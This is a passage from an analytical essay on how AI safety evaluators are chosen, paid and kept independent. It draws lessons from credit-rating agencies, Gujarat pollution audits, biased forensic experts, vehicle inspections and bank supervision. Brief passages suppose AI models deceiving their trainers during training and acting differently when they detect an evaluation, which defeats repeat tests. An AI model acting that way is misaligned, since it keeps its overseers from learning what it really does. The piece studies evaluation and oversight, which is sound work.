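Competition usually helps the paying customer, which in AI evaluation is the developer. A developer can commission reports from several evaluators and publish only a favourable one. Suppose that each evaluator is right 80% of the time, that their errors are independent and that all of them report honestly. A dangerous system then has a 20% chance of a favourable report from one evaluator, a 36% chance of at least one from two evaluators, and a 49% chance of at least one from three.

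If half of all systems are dangerous and each evaluator is independently right 80% of the time, a reader who sees one favourable report will put the chance of danger at 20%. But if a second evaluator found the system dangerous and that result was not published, the chance is actually 50%, because the two results cancel out. The published report then misleads the reader, even though the evaluator who wrote it was competent and honest.

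Bolton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, one honest agency serves the market better than two honest ones, though two honest agencies still do better than one that inflates its ratings. Competition reduces what an agency gains by inflating, because a second favourable rating adds less than the first and each agency can charge less for it. But competition usually also reduces what an agency has to lose. In a two-period version of the model, these effects cancel, and the condition for inflating is the same for one agency as for two. The damage from competition then comes entirely from issuers shopping for favourable ratings.

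Evidence from finance supports parts of this. Bolton and colleagues cite a study of corporate bonds in which ratings became higher and less accurate as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated nearly all of these bonds, which left little room for ratings shopping, so competition may also do harm in other ways. The evidence on shopping is mixed. Two studies found more downgrades among complex securities with only one rating, while another found no sign that securities with several ratings defaulted less.

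In the model, the problem is solved if the issuer pays before the test, whatever the result, and every rating becomes public. A second evaluator then helps, because the chance that both would clear a dangerous system is only 4% in the example above, and readers would see any disagreement. But an agency that has already been paid has little reason to work hard, so Bolton and colleagues also want a regulator to check the agencies' methods.

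Shopping for a favorable evaluation is harder in AI today because there are few evaluators and no common rating scale, but it could become easier as the market grows. Brundage and colleagues want both more auditors and standard terms of engagement to prevent shopping. The model suggests that the standard terms should come first.

### Repeat business and future access

An evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to please the client even if the current fee is fixed. Bolton and colleagues cite a survey by the CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals, in which 11% of 1,940 respondents said they had witnessed a rating agency change a rating under outside pressure. They also cite a study of mortgage securities from 2004 to 2006, which found that securities sold by large issuers later lost more value than those sold by small ones. Large issuers bring rating agencies more repeat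 business, though they may also have differed from small issuers in other ways.

The rating model leaves out part of this problem, because an honest agency loses one fee but keeps its future profits. Suppose instead that a harsh report also carries a probability *q* that the developer never invites the evaluator back. Leniency then pays when

*f* > (*e* × *d* − *q*) × *R*.

In the starting case above, a *q* of 10% is enough to make leniency worthwhile. If *q* is larger than the chance of exposure, an evaluator that charges nothing will also gain from leniency, and the more it values future access, the more it gains. For a non-profit, *R* could be the research it can do only with a developer's permission.

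*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work arguing that researchers who depend on industry resources face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might endanger their access. This pressure is hard to prove because it can operate without anyone making a threat.

Economists disagree about how much it matters that the rated party pays for its rating. *Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) presents a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them. The paper still finds a distortion, because issuers need not reveal the ratings they buy, and it raises concerns about regulators' reliance on ratings. That reliance could also be a problem in AI if laws require audits, since a developer that needs a certificate may care less about whether readers respect the auditor. But evaluators are scarce today, which gives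 them some bargaining power. A developer that drops a well-known evaluator after a harsh report may struggle to find a replacement that outsiders believe. The later evidence on who chooses and pays inspectors tests these incentives directly.

### Credibility with outsiders

Even an honest evaluator has to persuade people who cannot watch it work, and they judge it partly by who owns and pays it. In the rating model, sophisticated investors ignore a favourable rating when they know that inflating ratings is profitable. An honest company could therefore benefit from hiring an evaluator it does not control, because buyers and insurers would have more reason to believe the result.

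Separating evaluators from developers only on paper is not always better than no separation, because it can make a report more persuasive without making it any better. When a company publishes its own safety report, readers know whose opinion it is, but a report from an outside firm that depends on the company's goodwill may look more reliable than it is. Bolton and colleagues find that a rating agency that always inflates its ratings leaves the market worse off than having no agency, because trusting investors buy too much and sophisticated ones stay away.

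### The case for closeness

A developer's staff know how they built the system, which fixes they tried and which parts they don't understand. Much of that knowledge is never written down. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who can interview staff, attend meetings and read internal messages will notice assumptions and omissions that remote tests would not reveal.

Some dangers also arise before a model is released. It may start to deceive its trainers during training, and its developer may use it internally to write code or run experiments months before release. Outsiders who test only the released product would be too late to catch these dangers. The developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote testing, but it changes those systems constantly, so the copy would go out of date and the evaluator would have trouble checking its accuracy.

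Qualified people are scarce too. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluation groups will have to pull staff from other tests and research to place them inside developers. Many suitable candidates presumably work for developers or used to, so a strict ban on such ties would shrink the pool further. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. US law makes certain senior bank examiners wait one year before taking paid work with a bank they supervised. That restriction is modest in banking, but a year is a long time to be away from a field that changes as fast as AI.

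The need for secrecy can also favour keeping evaluators close to developers. Remote testing often requires a developer to send access credentials over the internet, and a thief who obtained them might steal a model or remove its safeguards. On-site evaluators can instead work in a locked room on the company's own machines. Lawyers in US patent cases already inspect an opponent's source code this way while remaining adversaries, using a secured computer from which they may take no copies.

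These are good arguments for access, but few of them require the developer to own or pay the evaluator. Working for the same company does make informal conversation easier, and an internal team can start work without first negotiating a contract, so developers need their own testers. It is harder to give an outside evaluator similar knowledge without making it dependent on the company.

### Four kinds of separation

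"Independent" can refer to at least four different things:

- Ownership is separate if the developer neither owns the evaluator nor directs its staff.
- Payment is separate if the evaluator's income does not depend on the developer.
- Personnel are separate if the evaluators have no recent job with the developer and no prospect of one.
- Location is separate if they work outside the developer's premises and computer systems.

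An evaluator can be separate in some of these ways and dependent in others:

| Arrangement | Ownership | Payment | Personnel | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety team | Dependent | Dependent | Dependent | Inside |
| Consultancy that tests remotely for a fee | Separate | Dependent | Separate, unless staff move between the firms | Outside |
| Donor-funded group with an embedded evaluator | Separate | Separate | Separate, unless the evaluator hopes for a job there | Inside |
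| Donor-funded group run by the developer's recent employees | Separate | Separate | Dependent | Outside |
| Government inspector stationed at the developer | Separate | Separate, if taxpayers fund the post | Separate, if a cooling-off rule applies | Inside |

Where evaluators work is a poor guide to how much they can see. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days working at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. An inspected party can also influence who inspects it without employing the inspectors. For instance, the International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent to each inspector it designates for that state, a requirement meant partly to protect industrial secrets.

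Control over access therefore matters in addition to the four kinds of separation. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, which is control over what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, funding and model access the test needs. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. The African projects that had design authority but lacked infrastructure authority were at most partially independent. This result follows partly from their definition, which requires that an independent evaluator can continue its work without risking its access. The distinction is still useful because a donor-funded group can write its own tests but lose access to the model it wanted to run them on.

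### How the 2026 proposals weigh distance and access

Separation has greater drawbacks in some of these respects than in others. An evaluator under separate ownership need not lose any knowledge if it has a right to see the same material as an employee. Separate payment need not reduce its knowledge either, although somebody else has to provide the money, perhaps through a pooled fund. With separate personnel, the evaluator loses some expertise. Separate location has the greatest drawbacks, because an evaluator outside the building loses both context and the safest way to handle secrets.

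Brundage and colleagues accept that separating evaluators from developers reduces the available personnel, but they try to avoid a loss of knowledge. They would give auditors deep access while keeping them free from commercial influence, and they rank audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate AI systems and might gain work from the proposal.

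Charnock and colleagues put more weight on where evaluators work. They recommend that developers start hosting evaluators now, continuously where possible, with the same access as employees who do similar work. A developer that refuses a request for information should have to tell the evaluator why. They judge that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, but their only evidence from AI is METR's visit to Anthropic and the investigation at OpenAI, both of which were short and narrow.

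Kalkar and colleagues object to the terms on which companies invite evaluators in. They fear that embedding evaluators will make it normal for evaluation to serve developers' purposes, with less benefit to the public and the many businesses that use AI. Their objection is weaker where evaluators have a legal right to be there. Charnock and colleagues point to banks, nuclear plants and meat producers, where inspectors already work on site under US statutes. Unlike a bank, an AI developer that hosts evaluators voluntarily can respond to a report it dislikes by ending the visits, unless its contract prevents it.

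## Experiments on who chooses and pays the evaluator

A favourable report from a paid evaluator is little evidence that payment influenced it, because the client may have deserved a good report. To measure the effect of payment, researchers can randomly vary how evaluators are chosen and paid, then check their findings independently. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this with auditors of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

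### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report.

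But the regulator, the auditors and the plants told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran through 2009 and 2010. The researchers put 233 plants at random into a new system with four parts:

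- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat measurements back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

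The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The table shows how many readings met the legal limits, calculated from the researchers' estimates across all pollutants.

| System | Auditors' readings within the limit | Back-checks within the limit | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
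| Old: the plant chooses and pays | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 |
| New: assignment, central pay and back-checks | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported more than a quarter of all readings as legal. The new system cut that share by about 80%.

The old system's auditors also often reported figures just under the legal limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. This clustering alone would not have proved fraud, but 59% of the back-checks were over the limit. That rules out the innocent explanations that plants cleaned their emissions just enough to pass, or that a lenient regulator set the limit at a level they could narrowly meet.

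Firms that worked under both systems (15 of the 34 firms in the second year) reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, which suggests that the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. Comparing the same firms' readings with back-checks showed a difference in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

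The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of these penalties, and those plants cleaned up most. A more honest AI evaluator might likewise change little at a developer if nobody with power over it acts on the findings.

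### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment introduced all parts of the new system together, so it does not identify the effect of payment alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that the parts would do much on their own. If plants could still choose their auditors, they would look for lenient ones even if a central pool paid the fee. Higher fees without back-checks would let auditors keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the client. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of measuring would still have a reason to invent the numbers.

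The evidence on the accuracy bonus is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began, with no such rise at the other plants. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the rise.

In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers raised the pool themselves and the plants contributed nothing. If a pooled fund for AI evaluation depended on voluntary contributions from developers, they could object to an evaluator by withholding money. The experiment can't show how well a pool works when contributors have that option.

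Random assignment was also easier in Gujarat than it would be in AI. An audit visit took about a day and followed a standard format, and more auditors volunteered than the new system could use. Evaluators of advanced AI systems are scarce, and they need time to learn how each developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues expect a similar difficulty in financial auditing, where learning a client's books is expensive, and suggest that assignments there might last longer than a year. Longer assignments would save effort but would also give the evaluator more time to grow attached to the client.

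### Experts who believe they have a side

Gujarat's auditors fabricated data, presumably knowingly. Most AI evaluators would never do that, so a more relevant question for them is whether a client can sway an expert who is trying to be fair.

In American court cases, experts for the prosecution tend to score an offender as more dangerous than experts for the defence do, even with the same scoring instrument. This may be because lawyers hire experts who already lean their way. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) excluded such selection by experiment. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

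The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which runs from 0 to 40, the gap averaged about three points in each of the three main cases, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as might happen at trial. In nearly a third of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher.

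The experts did not notice their own bias. After the study, the researchers sent them the scores so they could compare themselves with others, but Pacific Standard reports that the experts still did not recognize their bias.

The gap was smaller on the other instrument, the Static-99R, which is more structured and leaves less to judgement, as Palo Alto University notes in a summary of the experiment. AI evaluations also differ in how much judgement they require. A computer can mark a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about viruses, but somebody has to judge whether a strange passage in a model's reasoning shows an intention to deceive. A client would probably have more influence on the second task.

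A structured test doesn't remove the problem, because experts still choose how to present the score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 evaluators in cases about sexually violent offenders. Those who worked for the prosecution favoured ways of reporting that suggested the highest risk. Evaluators employed by state agencies reported more like the prosecution's experts than the defence's. The survey can't show whether employers influenced how evaluators reported scores or hired people who already reported that way.

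Murrie and colleagues varied only which side the experts believed had hired them. No one promised the experts more work for helpful scores, so the experiment probably understates the effect on evaluators whose careers depend on repeat clients. It also compares the two sides' scores only with each other, so it does not show how far either side's scores were from a neutral assessment.

Having someone other than the developer pay for an evaluation might replace one bias with another. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which people rated companies on behalf of investors, and the investor's position in the company influenced the ratings. The bias was weaker when the company's own investors were more sophisticated. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary. The same could happen in AI if an insurer paid for an evaluation and hoped to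 use it to justify a higher premium.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Researchers can rarely randomise who pays an evaluator, but sometimes one evaluator changes its payer while a competitor does not. Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970. Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, when it too switched to charging issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

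While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. The difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers too. An improving economy can't explain the change, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout and its ratings should have risen as well.

The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This reduced the issuer's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, a saving that Jiang and colleagues estimated at $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees, or whose lower credit quality gave their issuers more to gain from a better rating.

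This comparison had nothing like Gujarat's back-checks, and the Moody's ratings used as a benchmark could have been wrong. An issuer that pays an agency may also tell it more, so S&P's higher ratings could have been more accurate. The pattern across bonds fits a conflict of interest, but issuers with a lot to gain from a better rating also had the most reason to share good news. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which bonds later defaulted and whether the ratings had predicted those defaults.

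More recent data are consistent with Jiang and colleagues' main result. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the more commercially minded team that rated them. Both teams had the same employer, so the employer alone doesn't determine accuracy.

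A similar study of AI evaluators would need an evaluator that switched from donations to developers' fees, and another that tested the same systems but kept the same source of funding. Both would also need to use a common scale, like the bond agencies' letter grades, because readers couldn't detect a shift of a fifth of a category in reports written mostly in prose.

### Car inspections and nearby competitors

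In New York State, the government fixes the price of a vehicle emissions test, so drivers cannot pay more for a pass, but they can choose the testing station. Most stations also repair cars, and a loyal customer is worth far more to them than the test fee of $11 or $27. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate of more than $2,200 a year for servicing and repairs on a 2006 Jeep. The paper found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the station the next year.

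If inspection stations pass cars that pollute too much in order to keep customers, they should do so more often where customers can easily go elsewhere. Bennett and colleagues tested this with data from 28 million inspections at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They compared cars of the same model and allowed for age, mileage, year and area. Each additional station within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points.

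Only 7% of cars fail, so each extra competitor turned a little over 1 in 100 failures into a pass. The researchers estimate that the first competitor had about three times the average effect. Pass rates kept rising until a station had about six competitors nearby.

Stations in crowded areas may differ in other ways, for instance because their mechanics learn from each other. Several further comparisons make such explanations less likely:

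- At stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the police or a power company, pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby.
- A mechanic can fake a pass by erasing a car's stored fault codes, and the rules made this easier for cars from before the 2001 model year. Each competitor raised the pass rate of these older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones.
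- Competition had no clear effect on the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.
- New stations, which had few regular customers, responded to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones.

The researchers inferred the cheating from these patterns and did not retest the cars. The stations were also not placed at random. Still, it would be an odd coincidence if some other cause affected only the cars whose results were easy to fake and only the customers who were likely to leave.

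New York had a fixed fee, and the state inspected every station at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licences. Stations with more competitors were still more lenient. A fixed fee and occasional checks were evidently not enough to prevent leniency while customers could choose the inspector. This tentatively suggests that assigning auditors was an important part of the Gujarat reform, which the Gujarat experiment left open, though the two places differ in many other ways.

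Tightening the standard may not help much if inspectors can adjust the result. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* studied a change that made a state's vehicle emissions limits stricter. More than half of the vehicles that should have been at risk of failing under the new limits passed immediately. The number of test results also dropped sharply at the legal threshold.

Some AI developers promise extra safeguards once a model's abilities reach a certain level, so a similar cluster of results just below that level could be a warning sign. But finding such a cluster takes many results on the same scale, and, as the Gujarat data showed, an innocent explanation is possible until someone checks the readings.

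The size of the effect in New York can't be applied to AI evaluation, because an AI evaluator depends on a few developers, while each New York station had many small customers. If new AI evaluators behave like New York's new stations, those without regular clients would need the most scrutiny as the market grows.

### Telling readers about the conflict

The easiest response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it without removing it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make matters worse. In their experiments, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high.

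People who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest did not discount the advice as much as they should have. Disclosure also led advisers to exaggerate more, both because they felt that the warning gave them moral licence and to compensate for the discount they could expect from clients.

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose a jar holds $20. An adviser with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggests $24, and the client trusts the advice and guesses $24. If the adviser has to disclose the conflict, he suggests $30 instead. The client subtracts $4 to allow for the conflict and guesses $26, so her guess is $6 too high, compared with $4 without disclosure.

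The same researchers found further support for both of the advisers' motives in two of the studies reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Results from other laboratories are less consistent. Cain and Banker acknowledge this in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), noting that some experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the harm. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own work, since he helped run the original experiments, but the point is fair. Real advisers with a conflict are often sincere, as the forensic experts were, and it is hard to know how much to discount a sincere opinion.

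Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another experiment with jars of coins, in which advisers also had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition can help in this setting because someone guessing the value of a jar wants the truth and will leave an adviser who misleads her. In New York, competition was associated with worse vehicle inspections because drivers with polluting cars want to pass. AI evaluation paid for by the developer is closer to the New York inspections.

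Readers of an AI evaluation would also find it hard to learn from experience. After the experiment, anyone can count the coins and see how far off an estimate was. A regulator who reads that a developer paid for a report has no similar record of how far such reports have been wrong. The regulator also can't adjust a statement that a model is unlikely to help a terrorist by subtracting from it, as one can with a dollar estimate. Disclosure can still help researchers study how payment affects evaluations, a use these experiments do not measure. Jiang and colleagues could compare S&P's ratings before and after 1974 only because they knew who had paid for them. If AI evaluators publish their funding now, researchers may be able to make a similar comparison later.

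### Evaluation without a back-check

The Gujarat reform depended on engineering colleges that could measure the same chemicals, at the same outlets, with the same equipment. No instrument gives a comparable reading of how likely an AI system is to help someone build a weapon or to escape its developer's control. The nearest substitute is for a second evaluator to repeat the first one's test. That would expose invented results and careless work, but not a danger that the test itself misses, because both evaluators would report the same wrong answer.

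For the same reason, a bonus for accuracy could end up rewarding agreement between evaluators. Suppose a second evaluator finds a danger in 10 systems out of 100. A first evaluator who does no work and calls every system safe will agree with the second on 90 of them. Gujarat's auditors could not do this as easily because they had to match a measured quantity.

Another substitute is to plant something for the evaluator to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical contract that Rahman proposed in 2012, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes conditions at random and checks whether the monitor reports the change. In AI, a trusted third party could train a known fault into a copy of a model and see which evaluators find it. This would measure effort and honesty fairly well, but an evaluator that is good at finding planted faults could still miss a danger that nobody had thought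 to plant.

Repeat tests also fail when the subject can detect that it is being tested. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its filters for the day, whereas the back-checks came unannounced. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* recounts how Volkswagen went further, fitting cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the car ran. Figures from drivers' ordinary journeys were more reliable. If an AI model behaved differently whenever it detected an evaluation, a second evaluator using similar tests would be misled too, and reliable evidence would have to come from the model's ordinary use.

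The older studies also had much larger samples than a study of leading AI developers could have. Even 473 plants were too few to separate the effects of the different parts of the Gujarat reform, and the effect in New York was so small that measuring it took a very large number of inspections. There are only a few leading AI developers, so randomly assigning evaluators to them would take years to produce a clear result. The 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat therefore can't be used to predict the effect in AI, even if the same incentives apply.

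Murrie and colleagues' design would be much easier to transfer because it needs neither a back-check nor many developers. Researchers could give the same test results and transcripts to a few hundred qualified people, tell a random half that the developer had hired them and the rest that a public regulator had, and compare their conclusions. If the two groups' conclusions differed, the client must have influenced them, though nobody would know which group was closer to the truth.

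## Statistical studies of agencies with more than one goal

Researchers can't assign duties to government agencies at random, the way they assigned auditors in Gujarat. But they can compare US agencies that have a second goal with agencies that don't, because the government once graded nearly all of its programmes on a single scale and because several agencies with different duties enforce the same rules on banks. Carrigan made the broadest of these comparisons, across 144 federal agencies.

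### Scores for 144 federal agencies

Between 2002 and 2008 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rated federal programmes with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). OMB examiners worked with the agencies and scored each programme on its design, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results scores, which measured how far a programme had met its goals on a scale from 0 to 100 and made up half of the overall grade. He combined the scores of 1,062 programmes into one score per agency, giving more weight to programmes with larger budgets.

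PART also sorted programmes into types, such as regulation, grants, loans and research. Carrigan classed an agency as a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another type. An agency whose other staff only supported its regulatory work did not count.

| Kind of agency | Number of agencies | Average results score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
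| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and another function | 38 | 47.9 |

The multiple-purpose regulators scored 9 points lower than the other agencies taken together. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The gap was 9.5 points after Carrigan controlled for each agency's budget and political leaning, and the same when he controlled for budget and compared only agencies within the same department. A gap of 9.5 points is about a fifth of the average multiple-purpose regulator's score.

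Individual agencies varied much more than this. Multiple-purpose regulators scored from 2.5 to 86.8, so having a second function is a poor guide to how well a particular agency performs. Agencies that only regulated scored 15 points higher. That comparison would be the most useful one for a government deciding whether to give a testing body other duties, but it is based on only 11 agencies.

The multitask theory predicts that an agency will neglect whichever goal is harder to measure, but Carrigan's scores do not show this. At the multiple-purpose regulators, regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and other programmes 48.2, so neither seems to have gained at the other's expense. The theory could still be right, because OMB scored programmes against their stated goals, and an agency may leave hard-to-measure work out of those goals. An AI evaluator could meet a target for the number of systems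 it tested and still spend too little time looking for unfamiliar dangers.

Carrigan also checked whether mixing other types of programme lowers scores. Of six types, only services that federal employees provide directly had a statistically clear effect, of 11 points. He concluded that regulators find it particularly difficult to take on other functions. This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because some of the other estimates are large but imprecise. Agencies that combined loans with other programmes scored 7.7 points lower, and those that combined block grants with others scored 7.1 points lower. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect of zero or to show that such agencies do any better than multiple-purpose regulators.

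In a later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), Carrigan found that federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. By this account, an agency could regulate one industry and give grants to another without much trouble. CAISI's combination of roles is more troublesome, because it must help the same companies whose products it tests.

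### Weaknesses of the scores

PART was a project of President George W. Bush's administration, and agencies with more conservative leanings got higher scores. Carrigan measured these leanings by surveying academics, journalists and think-tank staff. The difference in leaning between the Department of Labor and the more conservative Department of the Interior corresponded to a difference of about 11 points in score, more than the gap for multiple-purpose regulators. Examiners may have favoured programmes they liked, or agencies may work better under a president who shares their aims. Political bias could explain Carrigan's main result only if it affected multiple-purpose regulators more than other agencies of similar leaning, which seems unlikely.

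A programme with easy goals will also score well, but Carrigan doubts that OMB demanded more from multiple-purpose regulators. OMB rated their regulatory and other programmes separately, sometimes with different examiners, and agencies had to consult outsiders when they changed their strategic goals. Examiners differed in skill, but random mistakes would tend to hide a gap between the groups rather than create one.

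A more serious limitation is that OMB did not rescore every programme each year, so Carrigan could not follow an agency as it gained or lost a function. Governments may give several functions to agencies whose work is already difficult, and those agencies would then score badly even with only one function each. Carrigan considers a different problem, that governments may break up agencies because they perform badly. This would remove some of the worst multiple-purpose regulators from his data, so the true gap would be larger than the one he found.

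Even a perfect score would show only that an agency had met its goals. It would not measure how many accidents the agency prevented or how many useful products it delayed.

### How much goal ambiguity explains

Carrigan tested whether multiple-purpose regulators do worse because their staff are unsure what the agency is trying to achieve. In 2006 and 2008, more than 200,000 federal employees completed a government survey that included the statement "I know how my work relates to the agency's goals and priorities". In multiple-purpose regulators, 29% strongly agreed, compared with 32% in other agencies. Agencies where more employees strongly agreed also got higher results scores, with a difference of 7 percentage points in agreement corresponding to about 4 points on the PART scale.

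When Carrigan controlled for the survey answers, the gap for multiple-purpose regulators shrank from 9.5 points to 8.2, so goal ambiguity explained about 14% of it. But when Carrigan compared agencies only within the same department, the survey answers explained almost nothing and the gap stayed at 9.5 points.

The survey question may be a poor measure of conflicting goals. A tester can know how her work serves both of her agency's goals and still have to choose between them. Carrigan suggests that difficulty coordinating an agency's tasks may explain some of the remaining gap, and he included this difficulty in his formal model.

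### Two examiners for the same bank

An agency's average score doesn't show which decisions its second goal affected. Bank supervision provides better evidence, because state and federal examiners take turns examining the same state-chartered banks at intervals fixed by law, and both apply the same rules. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that the two gave the same bank. Neither side chose which banks to examine or when, so differences between banks can't easily explain the results.

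Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. When a state and the Federal Reserve shared supervision of a bank, the Federal Reserve made 76% of the downgrades. Banks also reported more overdue loans and lower profits under federal examiners, so the examiner seems to have affected the banks' reported figures as well as their ratings.

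The banks' later history suggests that the federal examiners were not simply too harsh. Agarwal and colleagues report that a bank was more likely to get into severe distress later if its state examiners had been especially lenient compared with the federal ones. States with more lenient supervision also had more bank failures, but this is weaker evidence because a struggling local economy could both cause failures and make examiners reluctant to press the banks.

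Agarwal and colleagues attribute the leniency to the weight state regulators gave local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no sign that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking, but an earlier version of the paper had named industry capture as part of the explanation. The difference in ratings is therefore better established than the reason for it. State regulators also objected to the study because two of its four authors worked in the Federal Reserve system, which employs some of the tougher examiners.

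If state examiners were more lenient mainly out of concern for the local economy, their motive closely resembles a government's concern for its national AI companies. They apparently became more lenient without bribes or job offers, so rules against personal conflicts of interest would not have solved the problem. Differences in resources are a separate matter, because an AI institute with too few testers would miss dangers whatever its goals were.

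Rotation could also be useful in AI. Two evaluators with different duties could take turns testing each developer's new models, and a persistent difference between their findings would suggest that the duties mattered. As with random assignment, the small number of developers would make this slow. A developer's models also change faster than a bank's loans.

### Supervision when interest rates rise

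In *Does Monetary Policy Affect the Central Bank's Role in Bank Supervision?* (2003 manuscript, published as a journal article in 2005), Ioannidou tested whether the Federal Reserve's responsibility for monetary policy affects how it treats troubled banks. Every insured commercial and savings bank in the United States had the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation as its main federal supervisor. Only the Federal Reserve sets interest rates, so the other two served as a comparison.

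Ioannidou collected 1,013 formal actions from 1990 to 1998, which were legally enforceable orders and agreements requiring troubled banks to correct their problems. She estimated the chance that a supervisor would take such an action, controlling for the bank's size, capital, profits and bad loans and for the state of the economy.

When the main short-term interest rate rose by one percentage point from its average of 5.56%, the chance that the Federal Reserve would take formal action against a bank fell by about 22%. The chance for the other two agencies fell by less than 2%, well within the margin of error. Formal actions were rare, at about 4 for every 1,000 quarterly observations of a bank, so a 22% fall means that only a few more banks avoided action.

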